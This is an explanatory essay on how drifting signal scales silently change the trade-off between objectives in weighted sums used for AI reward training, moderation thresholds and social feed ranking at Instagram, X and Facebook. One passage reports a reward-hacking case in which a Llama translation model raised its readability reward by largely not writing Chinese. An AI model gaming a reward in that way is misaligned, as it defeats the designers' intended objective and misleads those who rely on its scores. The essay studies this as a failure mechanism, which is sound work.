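# How drifting signal scales change the balance between objectives in deployed AI systems

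## What a weight means when signals have different scales

Developers train, rank and evaluate many AI systems with a single number that adds up several signals. The training reward for a chatbot may combine a helpfulness score with a safety score, and a social network may order posts by predicted likes minus predicted reports. Each signal times its multiplier is a *term* of the sum, and the multiplier written in the formula is the term's *nominal weight*. Designers choose nominal weights to balance their objectives. But the balance also depends on how large each signal's values are, and those values can grow or shrink after deployment even if nobody changes the formula.

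### The same shares from two different changes

Suppose a company scores its assistant's answers as helpfulness plus safety, each with a weight of 1. Across the assistant's current answers, each signal has a standard deviation of 1 (a measure of how far scores typically lie from their average). The two signals are uncorrelated, so answers that score higher on one don't tend to score higher or lower on the other. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, and the variances of uncorrelated signals add, so the total has a variance of 2, half from each signal.

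Now the company replaces the model that scores helpfulness. The new model ranks answers in the same order but spreads its scores three times as widely. Helpfulness then has a standard deviation of 3 and a variance of 9, out of a total variance of 10, so its share of the variance rises from 50% to 90%. A term's *effective weight* is its share of the total's variation in a given set of data.

If answer A leads answer B by 1 unit of helpfulness on the old scale and trails it by 2 units of safety, A loses (1 − 2 = −1). Under the new model, the same lead in helpfulness counts as 3 units, so A wins (3 − 2 = +1), even though neither answer has changed. If both signals follow a bell curve, about 15 percent of randomly drawn pairs reverse, always with the more helpful answer overtaking the safer one.

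In a contrasting case, the company keeps its old helpfulness model but its users change. They start making a wider range of requests, some trivial and some far beyond the assistant's abilities, so the true helpfulness of its answers varies three times as much. The standard deviation is again 3 and the shares are again 90/10, but A still leads B by 1 and trails by 2, so it still loses. Helpfulness now decides more comparisons because large gaps in it have become common, but existing comparisons have the same results.

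| | At launch | New helpfulness model | More varied requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of helpfulness | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Shares of variance, helpfulness/safety | 50/50 | 90/10 | 90/10 |
| A's total minus B's | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Safety given up for one old unit of helpfulness | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Random pairs in which the safer answer wins | 75% | 60% | 60% |

An engineer who watched only the distribution of scores could not tell the last two columns apart. They differ in the *exchange rate*, which is how much of one objective, measured in fixed real units, the formula trades for one unit of another. The new helpfulness model causes a *change of units*, in which the same case now receives a different score and the exchange rate changes. The new requests cause a *change of spread*, in which cases are scored as before but differ from one another more (or less), and this changes the effective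 weight but not the exchange rate.

Both are forms of *silent reweighting*, a change in the balance between objectives caused by a change in signal sizes while the nominal weights stay the same. They call for opposite responses, because dividing the helpfulness weight by 3 restores every old verdict after the change of units but would itself alter the exchange rate after the change of spread.

### Importance and exchange rates

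Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, argue that weights in a weighted sum set trade-offs between variables and do not measure importance, although people who set weights tend to read them that way. They write about indices that rank countries by adding up economic and social variables, but the argument applies to any weighted sum. If one variable falls by one unit, a second must rise by the first weight divided by the second weight to keep the total unchanged. That ratio has units, whereas importance does not: a person can hold that protected species matter more than income without deciding how to measure either.

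Their example is an index in which one percentage point of protected species offsets 100 million euros of GDP, so the ratio of the two weights is 100 million. If the statisticians switch to GDP per head, the same policy might equate one point with 100 euros per head, and the ratio has to drop to 100. If they forget to change it, one point will offset 100 million euros per head. Expressing every variable as a percentage of the leading country's value does not remove the difficulty, because the offsetting sum is then 0.1 percent of the largest GDP but about 0.3 percent of the largest GDP per head.

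Some designers, however, choose weights to make each objective contribute a certain amount, without ever having an exchange rate in mind. Twitter's feed ranking is an example. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* explains that machine-learning models predict the probability of each kind of engagement with a post, and the algorithm multiplies each probability by its weight and adds up the results. A third-party page, the *Engagement Weight Calculator*, gives an example in which a like has a weight of 0.5 and a reply that the post's author then engages with has a weight of 75. A 20 percent chance of a like adds 0.10 to the score, while a 1 percent chance of such a reply adds 0.75. According to Twitter's documentation, which the page quotes, the company originally chose the weights so that each term would contribute a nearly equal amount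 on average.

*Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) applies a similar idea to training. It sets each reward's initial weight to 1 divided by that reward's standard deviation, measured on about 5 percent of the training data, and then doubles the weight of the highest-priority reward.

Equal contribution is a sensible way to choose starting weights for signals that have no natural units, but the contributions need not stay equal forever. Twitter's weights also imply an exchange rate of 150 expected likes for one expected reply of the kind described. If likes became twice as common, that rate would stay the same while their contribution doubled. Whether this is a fault depends on what the designers meant to hold fixed. Where a signal measures real harm, the exchange rate seems the better thing to hold fixed, because the amount of helpfulness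 that justifies a given risk should hardly depend on what other users are asking. In either case, the weights reflect the sizes of the signals when someone chose them.

### Some vocabulary from reinforcement learning

Much of the evidence on drifting scales comes from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces it with a thermostat. The *state* is the room's temperature, and the *action* is turning the heater on or off. The *reward* is a number for how good the result is, here 1 if the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 if not. The *policy* is the rule for choosing actions, such as "heater on below 70°F", which training changes. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, often with later rewards counting for less. A *value function* estimates the expected return from a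 given state onwards. The *advantage* of an action is how much better it does than the policy's average action in the same state.

For a language model, the prompt is the state and the reply is the action, and the whole reply usually gets one reward. Nobody can write down a formula for a good reply, so developers train a *reward model*, a network that learns from human comparisons to score each reply. They usually subtract a penalty for departing from a *reference model*, a copy of the model saved before this stage of training. The penalty grows as the two models' probabilities for the same replies diverge, and a multiplier, β, sets its strength. *Standardising* a signal means subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that it has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

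Reward minus β times the penalty is a weighted sum of two terms. If the reward model's scores triple and β stays the same, the policy trains as if someone had cut β to a third of its value.

Effective weight also affects learning. An advantage compares a reply with the average reply, so a term that is the same for every reply has no effect on what the policy learns, and a term that varies a lot dominates the comparison. The speech synthesis experiments in *FlowTTS-GRPO* (2026) fit this explanation, since the reward with the higher standard deviation had more influence on the advantage under the same weighting.

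### How scales move after deployment

A signal's scale changes most obviously when its scoring model is replaced or recalibrated. OpenAI runs a moderation service that scores text and images from 0 to 1 for each of several categories of harm. OpenAI states in its developer guide that it plans to upgrade the underlying model continuously, and that custom policies built on the scores "may need recalibration over time". One such upgrade came in September 2024, when OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* announced scores that match the actual probability of a violation more closely, and promised that they would be much more consistent across future models. Better calibration is an improvement, but it also changes the scale. If a developer subtracts ten times the violence score from a quality score, the upgrade changes how much quality offsets a given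 level of violence. The change is probably uneven, since recalibration seldom stretches a scale by the same factor everywhere.

Reward models are especially prone to this because their training only loosely constrains the scale of their scores. In the standard design, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) sets out, the gap between two replies' scores determines the predicted probability that people prefer one to the other. A gap of 0 means 50 percent, a gap of 1 about 73 percent and a gap of 3 about 95 percent. Adding a constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged. The size of a gap reflects the model's confidence, but Sun and Shen (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only needs to get the order right. Any stretching that preserves the order leaves it just as good at picking the better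 reply. Two equally accurate reward models can therefore differ threefold in the spread of their scores, and they will behave quite differently when those scores are added to other terms.

Researchers have long worked around differences in scale by standardising reward scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) scored 5,000 outputs with each of its reward models and standardised each model by its own mean and standard deviation before comparing them. In an early OpenAI study, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) retrained the reward model 19 times during a run, each time with a new random final layer. They kept the scale consistent by standardising its scores against those for replies from the original language model.

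Scales also move when the inputs change, as in the example of the more varied requests. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) measured the mean and variance of two translation rewards on one year's competition texts and kept them fixed. They caution that these statistics differ between subject areas in a later year's texts. If the scorer is unchanged, this is a change of spread. But a learned scorer can become unreliable on material unlike its training data, and a point of score may then represent less real helpfulness than before. Rescoring the old cases would not reveal this, because their scores would be the same.

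A system that keeps learning changes its own inputs. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) notes that the size of the values an agent must predict can change each time its policy does. For example, an agent that gets better at a game collects larger returns under the same scoring rule. Ziegler and colleagues faced the related danger that their policy would drift towards replies the reward model had never seen, so they gathered new human comparisons throughout the run.

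The remaining route is saturation. A *saturated term* is a reward that nearly every output already earns in full, so its remaining variation is mostly noise. In *SAW*, He, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to call software tools, with equal weights on a reward for correct calls and a reward for correct format. The correctness reward levelled off around step 25 to 30, while the format reward rose mostly after that. When a term saturates, its spread collapses and its effective weight falls, even though the exchange rate hasn't changed. The remaining noise can still do harm. In the paper's example with four answers, one reward is near 1.0 with random variations of 0.03, and the other has just begun to distinguish one answer, with a reward of 0.04. When the two rewards are added, the noise cancels that answer's progress, and another answer ranks first by luck.

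### Deliberate reweighting and reward hacking

Twitter's documentation also states that the company has periodically adjusted its weights to improve platform metrics. This is ordinary, deliberate reweighting, and the new values appear in the code. An automatic rule can also change a weight. In some runs, Ziegler and colleagues used a controller that raised or lowered β by up to 2 percent per update to keep the policy at a chosen distance from the original model. This changed the balance between objectives by changing the nominal weight, so anyone who logged β could see it.

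Silent reweighting differs from reward hacking, which *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes as a policy exploiting errors in a reward model to get high scores without improving quality. Reward hacking requires a faulty measure and can happen with a single signal, whereas silent reweighting requires at least two signals and can happen even when all of them are perfectly accurate, as both scores in the running example could be.

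When a change in scale shifts the balance between objectives unnoticed, it can lead to reward hacking. Ziegler and colleagues use a KL penalty partly to keep the policy within the range where the reward model is valid. If the reward scores triple and the penalty stays the same, training can push the policy further out, where the reward model makes errors. Similarly, one reward can grow large enough to outweigh another that might have corrected for its errors.

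Ichihara and colleagues observed this in translation from English into Chinese, with one reward for accuracy and another, more variable, for readability. Under a plain sum, a Llama model learned to raise its readability score by not writing Chinese at all. The share of non-Chinese outputs rose from 14.7 percent before training to 68.7 percent. It was 5.6 percent when the experimenters rescaled the two rewards to equal variance, and 1.2 percent when they kept the plain sum but added a heavy penalty for text in the wrong language to the readability measure. Correcting either the imbalance or the faulty readability measure therefore prevented most of the damage. The imbalance was present from the start of training and did not arise through drift, so the experiment supports the mechanism but does not show how often deployed systems fail this way.

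## Measuring how much each term counts

Anyone with the formula and a sample of scored translations could have measured the imbalance in Ichihara and colleagues' translation experiment before training began. The same audit works for any weighted sum, given the nominal weights, each signal's score for a sample of cases, and some knowledge of what a point on each signal means in practice. Four useful measures are the exchange rate, the effective weight, the correlation ratio, and the number of decisions that change when a term is dropped. They measure different things, so which term counts most can depend on the measure used.

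All of these measures except the exchange rate depend on the sample, which should contain cases that compete with one another. Suppose an assistant's helpfulness scores have a variance of 9 across all its answers, with 8 coming from some requests being easier than others and 1 from differences between answers to the same request. Safety scores have a variance of 1, all from differences between answers to the same request. If the two signals are uncorrelated, helpfulness accounts for 90 percent of the variance in a sample of all answers. But if the system only ever chooses between answers to the same request, the relevant figure is 50 percent.

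### Four measures

The exchange rate is how much of one objective is traded for another under the formula. It is the ratio of two nominal weights, converted into real units. Suppose one point of the safety score corresponds to 2 fewer harmful answers per 1,000, and one point of helpfulness to 10 more solved problems per 1,000. With equal weights, 5 extra solved problems then offset one extra harmful answer. Most of the work is finding out what a point means, for instance by having people label answers with different scores.

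The effective weight measures how much of the variation in current totals comes from each term. Stanley and Wang introduced it in 1968 in research on psychological testing. Their formula is

cov(wᵢxᵢ, y) / var(y)

where xᵢ is a signal, wᵢ its nominal weight and y the total. The covariance (cov) of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means, and the variance of a quantity is its covariance with itself. Because the total is the sum of its terms, the effective weights always add up to 1. For uncorrelated signals, each one is simply the term's own variance divided by the variance of the total. If two signals are correlated, their covariance enters the total's variance twice, and the formula credits it once to each term.

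Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Ratings and rankings*, prefer the correlation ratio, which Karl Pearson devised in 1905. It answers the question of how much the variance of the total would fall, on average, if one signal could be held fixed. A simple way to estimate it is to group cases by their score on that signal, average the totals within each group, and divide the variance of those averages by the variance of all totals. Paruolo and colleagues fit a smooth curve instead of using groups. If the relationship is a straight line, the correlation ratio equals the squared correlation between the signal and the total. (In language-model training, the correlation between each reward and the advantage similarly indicates which reward dominates.)

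When signals are independent, the correlation ratio and the effective weight are equal. They differ when signals move together, because a signal's correlation ratio also includes the effects of other signals that vary with it. The ratios can therefore add up to more than 1, and a signal with a nominal weight of zero can have a high ratio.

A drop-one test counts how many decisions depend on a term. The auditor recalculates every total without the term and counts the pairs of cases whose order reverses. If the system compares totals with a threshold, as a content filter might, replacing the term with its average is better than deleting it, because deletion would shift every total. In the running example, dropping the safety term reverses 25 percent of random pairs at launch, but only 10 percent once the new helpfulness model has tripled the spread of helpfulness scores.

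The result of this test depends heavily on how much the signals agree. *Composite Indices*, by Foster, McGillivray and Seth, examines the related question of how many comparisons in three published indices are robust to the choice of weights. It links the answer to the statistical association between the components and to Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. When the signals all rank cases alike, changing the weights or removing a term makes little difference.

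### A dean's index of professors

Paruolo and colleagues illustrate the effect of variances and correlations with the example of a university dean who wants publications, teaching and administrative work to count equally. The dean averages the three scores, giving each a weight of one third. The scores are uncorrelated and follow bell curves, but the publication score has a variance of 7 and the other two each have a variance of 1.

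The variance of the average is (7 + 1 + 1)/9 = 1. The covariance of publications with the average is 7/3, which multiplied by the weight of 1/3 gives an effective weight of 7/9, or 78 percent. For teaching and administration, the covariance is 1/3 and the effective weight is 1/9, or 11 percent each. Squared correlations give the same figures. For teaching, the square of 1/3 divided by the product of the two variances, both 1, is 1/9.

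Both the journal article *Ratings and rankings*, by Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, and its 2011 preprint give 1/63 for the two smaller figures. That cannot be right, because the article shows that the correlation ratios must add up to 1 in a case like this, and 7/9 + 1/63 + 1/63 is only 0.81. The two figures should each be 1/9, which gives teaching a seventh of the influence of publications, not a forty-ninth. The example still shows equal weights producing very unequal influence.

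Standardising the scores would remove this inequality, but correlations between them can still make their effective weights unequal. Suppose all three scores have a variance of 1, teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, and publications are uncorrelated with both. The sum of the three scores then has a variance of 3 + 2 × 0.7 = 4.4. The effective weight of publications is 1/4.4, or 23 percent, and the effective weight of teaching is 1.7/4.4, or 39 percent. The correlation ratios are further apart, at 1/4.4 = 0.23 for publications and 1.7²/4.4 = 0.66 for teaching.

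| | Unequal variances: publications | Unequal variances: teaching | Correlated scores: publications | Correlated scores: teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points of administration that offset one point | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Effective weight | 78% | 11% | 23% | 39% |
| Correlation ratio | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.66 |
| Random pairs reversed if the term is dropped | 34% | 11% | 16% | 14% |

Paruolo and colleagues imagine a professor complaining that teaching counts about three times as much as publications in the index, and that research has become dispensable. The correlation ratios support the factor of three, but the effective weights differ only by a factor of 1.7. The drop-one test ranks publications slightly above teaching, because the administration score carries much of the same information as the teaching score, whereas nothing else in the index could replace publications. The professor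 is right that a high total is better evidence of someone's teaching than of their research. But an extra point for publications still raises the total by exactly as much as an extra point for teaching, so it would be a mistake to stop publishing.

### Six published indices

Few real indices closely match their stated weights on this measure. Paruolo and colleagues calculated correlation ratios for two university rankings, two versions of the United Nations' Human Development Index, an index of African governance and an index of sustainability. The table shows some of the larger discrepancies.

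| Index | Term | Nominal weight | Correlation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times Higher Education ranking, 2008 | Opinion of academics | 40% | 0.81 |
| | Opinion of recruiters | 10% | 0.54 |
| | Teachers per student | 20% | 0.21 |
| Human Development Index, 2009 | GDP per head | 33% | 0.84 |
| | Enrolment in education | 11% | 0.81 |
| Sustainable Society Index | Sustainable use of resources | 29% | 0.64 |
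| | Sustainable world | 29% | 0.06 |

Saltelli, Saisana and Paruolo rescale these ratios to add up to 100 percent so that they can be compared with the weights (*Weights and importance in linear aggregation*). Recruiters' opinion then accounts for 24 percent of the Times Higher Education ranking, more than double its nominal 10 percent. Teachers per student, the ranking's measure of teaching, accounts for 9 percent, compared with a nominal 20 percent.

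In the 2009 Human Development Index, all four indicators have nearly the same influence although their weights range from 11 to 33 percent. Their correlations with one another lie between 0.70 and 0.81, so each ranks countries in roughly the same order, and Paruolo and colleagues call the weights "little more than cosmetic". In the sustainability index, some components are negatively correlated, so one nearly disappears from the total even though its weight is among the largest. Influence matched weight most closely in the 2010 Human Development Index, whose three equally weighted components had correlation ratios of 0.84, 0.87 and 0.90. That version multiplied its components instead of adding them, but adding them would have balanced them just as well because their variances and covariances were similar.

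One remedy is to choose the nominal weights that produce the desired importance. Paruolo and colleagues prove that, for any chosen proportions, exactly one set of weights adding up to 1 makes the squared correlations match. If that set includes a negative weight, no set of non-negative weights can match those proportions. They tried this on the five indices that add up their components, and four needed negative weights. The exception was the sustainability index, where "sustainable world" would need a weight of 0.41 and "sustainable use of resources" a weight of 0.16 to have equal importance.

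For example, suppose helpfulness and safety are standardised and have a correlation of 0.7, and the designers want safety to have a third of the importance of helpfulness. Even if they give safety no weight, safer answers also tend to be more helpful, so safety's squared correlation with the total is 0.49, compared with 1 for helpfulness. They could reduce this to a third only by giving helpfulness a weight of about 1.26 and safety a weight of about −0.26, and no sensible designer would penalise safety to get the intended balance.

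The example suggests that the difficulty is partly due to the correlation ratio. If the designers aimed instead for effective weights of 75 and 25 percent, also a three-to-one ratio, they could use weights of 1 and 0.39. An unattainable target may therefore mean only that two objectives overlap too much for the correlation ratio to separate them.

### What a gap between weight and influence means

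Munda and Nardo would object to the comparison. If a weight in a linear sum is a rate of substitution, it isn't meant to set a term's share of the variance, so a mismatch between the two isn't an error. On this view, a large effective weight may be what the designers should want, as with the more varied requests in the running example.

Paruolo and colleagues accept that weights are rates of substitution, but they object that people who build indices choose and present them as degrees of importance. In one common method, experts distribute 100 tokens among the variables, giving more to the ones they consider more important. If the builders say that teaching has 20 percent of the importance but it has only 9 percent of the influence, their description of the index is misleading even if the arithmetic is correct.

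This is a fair complaint, but a gap between weights and correlation ratios doesn't always mean that one signal has an unfair advantage in scale. Paruolo and colleagues divide each weight by the largest weight and each correlation ratio by the largest correlation ratio, then report the biggest difference between the two results. If two independent, standardised signals have weights of 2 and 1, their correlation ratios are 0.8 and 0.2, because the ratios depend on the squares of the weights. The gap is then |1/2 − 1/4| = 0.25, even though the signals have the same scale. A gap of zero would therefore be the wrong standard for most formulas with unequal weights. For comparison, the gap is 0.36 for the Shanghai university ranking and 0.63 for the 2009 Human Development Index.

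Munda and Nardo recommend choosing weights by the trade-off method from decision analysis. The designers compare two cases that differ on only two signals, and adjust one score until they have no preference between the cases. If they would accept a loss of 1 point of safety for a gain of 2 points of helpfulness, the safety weight should be twice the helpfulness weight. With five signals they need four such judgements. Munda and Nardo concede that this is much harder than handing out tokens, and that it assumes scores without uncertainty. A learned reward model's scores are uncertain, so the method can only give approximate weights for them. It still produces a record of what the designers meant, which an auditor can compare with the formula.

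For people who want weights to express importance, Munda and Nardo recommend a different kind of rule, based on the work of the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. In an example from Saltelli and colleagues, country A beats country B on solid waste, inequality and crime, whose weights add up to two thirds, while B has higher GDP and lower unemployment. A wins by two thirds to one third. Only the order of the countries on each indicator matters, not the size of the differences, so stretching a scale cannot change the result.

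The drawback is that a tiny advantage counts as much as a huge one. With only two objectives, the one with the larger weight decides the outcome whenever the two conflict. An assistant that gave safety slightly more weight than helpfulness would always prefer the safer answer, even if it was useless and only marginally safer. Most designers who combine helpfulness with safety want to trade one against the other, so they need an exchange rate between them.

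### Weights and the ranges behind them

Decision analysts, who help people choose between options with several attributes, have studied how weights depend on scales. They often rescale each attribute so that the worst available option scores 0 and the best scores 10. One point is then a tenth of the range between them, so the real amount it represents changes with the available options. To keep the same trade-off between real amounts of each attribute, an attribute's weight has to grow in proportion to its range.

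Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, shows what can happen when weights aren't adjusted for the range of values on each criterion. A buyer gives price a weight of 0.7, and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. The cheapest, a Cavalier, is worst or joint worst on everything else, but it totals 7.0 because the $200 price range is stretched to ten points. The most expensive, an Accord, is best on everything except price and totals 3.0. (Monat prints 0.3, but the listed scores add up to 3.0.) When Monat adjusts all the weights for the ranges, the weight of price falls to 0.18, and the Accord wins by 8.2 to 1.8.

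People seldom make this adjustment well. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt ran two early experiments in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives* (1978) and, according to Monat, found a negligible response to range. Fischer compared three ways of asking for weights in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995). Direct ratings of importance did not respond to the range. People adjusted more when they rated the value of moving from the worst outcome to the best (swing weights) or made explicit trade-offs, but still too little. On a scale from 0 (no adjustment) to 1 (full adjustment), Monat gives Fischer's results as 0.12 for direct ratings, 0.62 for swing weights and 0.63 to 0.78 for trade-offs.

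Fischer concludes that analysts should ask for swing weights or trade-offs. Monat concludes instead that if people have stable views about importance and are reluctant to change them, analysts should keep the weights and hold the scales constant. The buyer would decide once which price scores 0 and which scores 10, and use those two prices whatever is for sale.

Either solution requires a stated range. "Safety counts twice as much as helpfulness" has no definite meaning without the starting and ending levels of each. The same applies to weights on signals that an engineer standardises by the spread of their latest scores. That spread works like the range of the cars on offer, so the exchange rate changes with the data while the nominal weights stay the same.

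### Cases the measures get wrong

Effective weights can be negative. Suppose helpfulness has a standard deviation of 3 and safety has one of 1, as after the change of helpfulness model, but more helpful answers now tend to be less safe, with a correlation of −0.5. The total then has a variance of 9 + 1 − 3 = 7. The effective weight of helpfulness is 7.5/7, or 107 percent, and the effective weight of safety is −0.5/7, or −7 percent. Paruolo and colleagues object that such figures cannot be shares of anything. This is one reason they prefer the correlation ratio, which is never negative. In this example, it is 0.89 for helpfulness and 0.04 for safety.

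However, the correlation ratio loses the minus sign, and that sign means that answers with higher totals tend to be less safe than average. The formula still rewards safety, since an extra point of safety adds a full point to the total. If the scores follow bell curves, dropping the safety term would reverse the order of 11 percent of random pairs.

Effective weights also miss nonlinear relationships. Suppose the safety score depends only on helpfulness, and is highest for answers of average helpfulness and falls with the square of the distance from that average. The two signals can then have a correlation of zero, and helpfulness can have an effective weight of only a third. But helpfulness determines the total exactly, so the correlation ratio is 1.

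The correlation ratio needs more data than the straight-line version. Its estimate depends on how closely the fitted curve follows the individual cases, and a flexible curve can closely fit almost any small sample. In the African governance index, which covers about fifty countries, the estimate for participation and human rights ranged from 0.43 to 1.00 depending on the smoothing. An auditor with a small sample should report such a range, or use the straight-line version and check a plot for obvious curves.

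Rare and extreme cases are probably the most serious problem in measuring safety terms. Suppose one answer in 10,000 contains dangerous instructions and receives a 10-point penalty, while helpfulness has a standard deviation of 1 and is unrelated to the danger. The penalty has a variance of about 0.01, so its effective weight is 1 percent, and dropping it would reverse only about one random pair in 10,000. Yet it decides practically every comparison that involves a dangerous answer, as intended. An auditor who looked only at averages might remove it as useless. Auditors should therefore repeat the drop-one test on a sample of dangerous cases, and for such terms the exchange rate deserves more attention than any share of the variance.

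## Evidence from deployed systems

Engineers and journalists have described signals that changed size, weights that depended on old data and rewards that lost influence at Instagram, X, Facebook and OpenAI. None of these accounts gives a rate, such as the share of model updates that reversed the order of existing cases. None describes a clean case of silent reweighting either, which would need unchanged nominal weights, a measured change in a signal's size and different decisions as a result. The evidence is strong that scales change in deployed systems, but much weaker that these changes upset the balance between objectives.

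### Instagram's volatile scores

*Five things I learned about working on content quality at Instagram*, published by Instagram Engineering in January 2020, describes the engineer Brunno Attorre's year of filtering harmful and offensive posts out of Instagram's recommendations. Classifiers scored each post, and the filter at first applied thresholds to the raw scores. Attorre found this too volatile because the classifiers depended on many other systems, and a fault in any of them could shift the scores and suddenly change what users saw.

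A fault that gives the same posts different scores is a change of units. Although a filter isn't a weighted sum, its threshold acts like a weight because it determines how many harmless posts the company will lose to catch one more harmful post. If the scores shift while the threshold stays fixed, that tradeoff changes.

The team moved both its filter and its ranking system from raw scores to percentiles. Suppose a filter removes every post that scores above 0.8, which is 1 percent of posts, and a fault then raises all scores by 10 percent. Posts that used to score 0.73 now cross the threshold, so the filter removes too many. A filter that removes the top 1 percent would still remove the same posts. But if the share of harmful posts really rose from 1 to 3 percent, the percentile filter would miss two thirds of them, whereas an accurate classifier with a fixed threshold would catch them all.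 Attorre's alternative, which the team had not yet built, was to recalibrate the scores every day against a newly updated dataset so that each score kept the same meaning.

*Lessons Learned at Instagram Stories and Feed Machine Learning*, from Instagram Engineering, describes a different problem with scales. Instagram's feed engineers wanted to rank photos by the probability of a like and videos by the probability that the viewer would watch most of the video. They could not merge the two lists directly because these probabilities have very different distributions, so they fitted a mapping from each distribution to a common bell curve. For example, a photo with a 5 percent chance of a like might score higher than 84 percent of photos and receive a 1. A video with a 40 percent chance of being mostly watched might be average for a video and receive a 0, so the photo would rank above it.

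The engineers write that they can now "unambiguously" call one piece of content better than another. This claim seems too strong, because the mapping assumes that an average photo is as good as an average video. If videos improved and the engineers refitted the mapping, the average video would still receive a 0.

The engineers also report that users' habits change over time and around events such as the Super Bowl, and they track the drift in key behaviours to judge how stale their models are. In many tests of new features, engagement also rose at first and slowly returned to normal, and some effects took more than a month to level off. An engineer who set weights during those weeks would be fitting them to temporary signal sizes. Two experiments of this kind interacted badly within hours of launch and led to a "rather serious post-mortem", though the engineers do not explain what went wrong.

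Both posts are first-hand accounts, and together they describe changes in units and in user behaviour as ordinary events. They give no figures for how often either kind of change happened or how many rankings changed.

### X's weights and the rarity of reports

Twitter originally chose its ranking weights so that each action would contribute nearly equally on average, according to the rule quoted in the *Engagement Weight Calculator*. Each weight therefore had to be inversely proportional to the average probability of its action. If viewers like a typical post 2 percent of the time and report it 0.002 percent of the time, a like weight of 0.5 requires a report weight of −500. The weights thus reflect how common each action was when Twitter chose them.

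According to *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, by 2023 a like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 13.5 and a report −369. Twitter had adjusted the weights since first setting them, so nobody can reliably infer the original frequencies from them. If these weights had still followed the original rule, replies would have been 27 times rarer than likes, and reports 738 times rarer.

The company, now called X, released more code in 2026. The notes to its May release (X, 2026) gave the same kind of formula as in 2023 but not the weights, which followed in August. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news article on the release, gives a weight of 0.5 for a like and −234 for a report. Many readers concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, so on 14 August X's developers added a comment to the code explaining that the weights multiply the probability that a particular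 viewer will take an action, not counts of past actions. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a large weight to affect the score at all.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of the code, therefore calls the 468 figure a myth. The figure is wrong as a statement about counts, but the formula still weights an expected report 468 times as heavily as an expected like. The comment also shows that the like and report terms no longer contribute equally on average. If reports are exactly a thousand times rarer than likes, the report term averages 0.234 for every 0.5 from likes, or 47 percent as much, and it averages less if reports are rarer still.

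However, a term's average contribution can understate its influence. A typical post, with a report probability of 0.002 percent, loses about 0.005 points. A post that viewers are fifty times as likely to report loses 0.234 points, which is as much as a 47 percent chance of a like would add. A term's effective weight depends on these differences between posts, so it may still differ from that of other terms after their average contributions have been equalised.

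Suppose the predicted probability of a report doubled for every post. X should halve the weight on reports if a new model had started to overestimate them, but not if posts had become twice as objectionable. The probability might also have doubled because X made the report button easier to find. The predictions would then be accurate, but the average report would reflect a milder complaint, so the formula would give up more likes than before to avoid the same amount of harm. Accurate predictions don't guarantee a stable trade-off between the objectives the designers care about.

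X's formula also includes predicted viewing time alongside its probability terms. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports a weight of 0.004 for each second someone is predicted to spend on a post. If the chance of a like is 2 percent, 2.5 seconds of viewing contribute as much as the like term. Because a probability can't exceed 1, each probability term is limited to the size of its weight. Viewing time has no natural limit, and it would probably grow if people began posting longer videos.

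X has kept changing the weights. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Peter Mick, a commentator who follows the code releases, compares the values up to early December 2026. The table combines these values with those from August and adds the number of expected likes that one expected negative action offsets.

| Predicted action | Weight in August | Weight in December | Likes offset in August | Likes offset in December |
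|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 | – | – |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 | 86 | 79 |
| Block | −31.2 | −31.2 | 62 | 44 |
| Mute | −58.8 | −58.8 | 118 | 83 |
| Report | −234 | −234 | 468 | 331 |

X made the "not interested" weight 29 percent larger and the like weight 42 percent larger, so the "not interested" penalty fell when measured in likes. The report weight stayed the same, so an expected report now offsets 29 percent fewer likes.

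These changes are deliberate and visible in the code, but their effect on the actual balance between objectives is unclear. If a new model predicted like probabilities 29 percent lower than before, a like weight of 0.708 would have restored the old balance almost exactly, but if the predictions had not changed, the same weight would have favoured likes. Mick reports no explanation from X. The "not interested" weight rose in steps of 10, 10, about 1.5 and 5 percent, which looks more like adjustment by judgement or experiment than recalculation from the action's current frequency.

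Twitter already needed to change its weights often in 2023, when the Knight First Amendment Institute explained that the company stored them separately from the rest of the code for this reason. By then, Twitter had updated the public weights file once, soon after releasing it.

In July 2026, X found a different kind of fault, a missing signal. Nikita Bier, its head of product, said that data on mutual follows "was missing from the algo", so users saw fewer of their friends in replies (Ammon News' *X just tweaked its algorithm to make it more friendly, less battleground* (2026)). X responded by boosting people's replies to their friends' posts (Moon's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026)). A missing signal has an effective weight of zero, whatever its nominal weight. But Bier did not say whether the algorithm had ever included the data, so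 it may have been left out from the start.

### Facebook's unlimited scores

Facebook also ranked each post by a weighted sum of many signals. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) describes internal documents in which the average score was a few hundred and a few posts scored as high as a billion. In 2019 a Facebook data scientist found that the scores had no upper limit. Facebook demoted posts that its algorithms judged to be bad by cutting their scores, in some cases by half, so a post with a high enough score could still rank near the top after being demoted.

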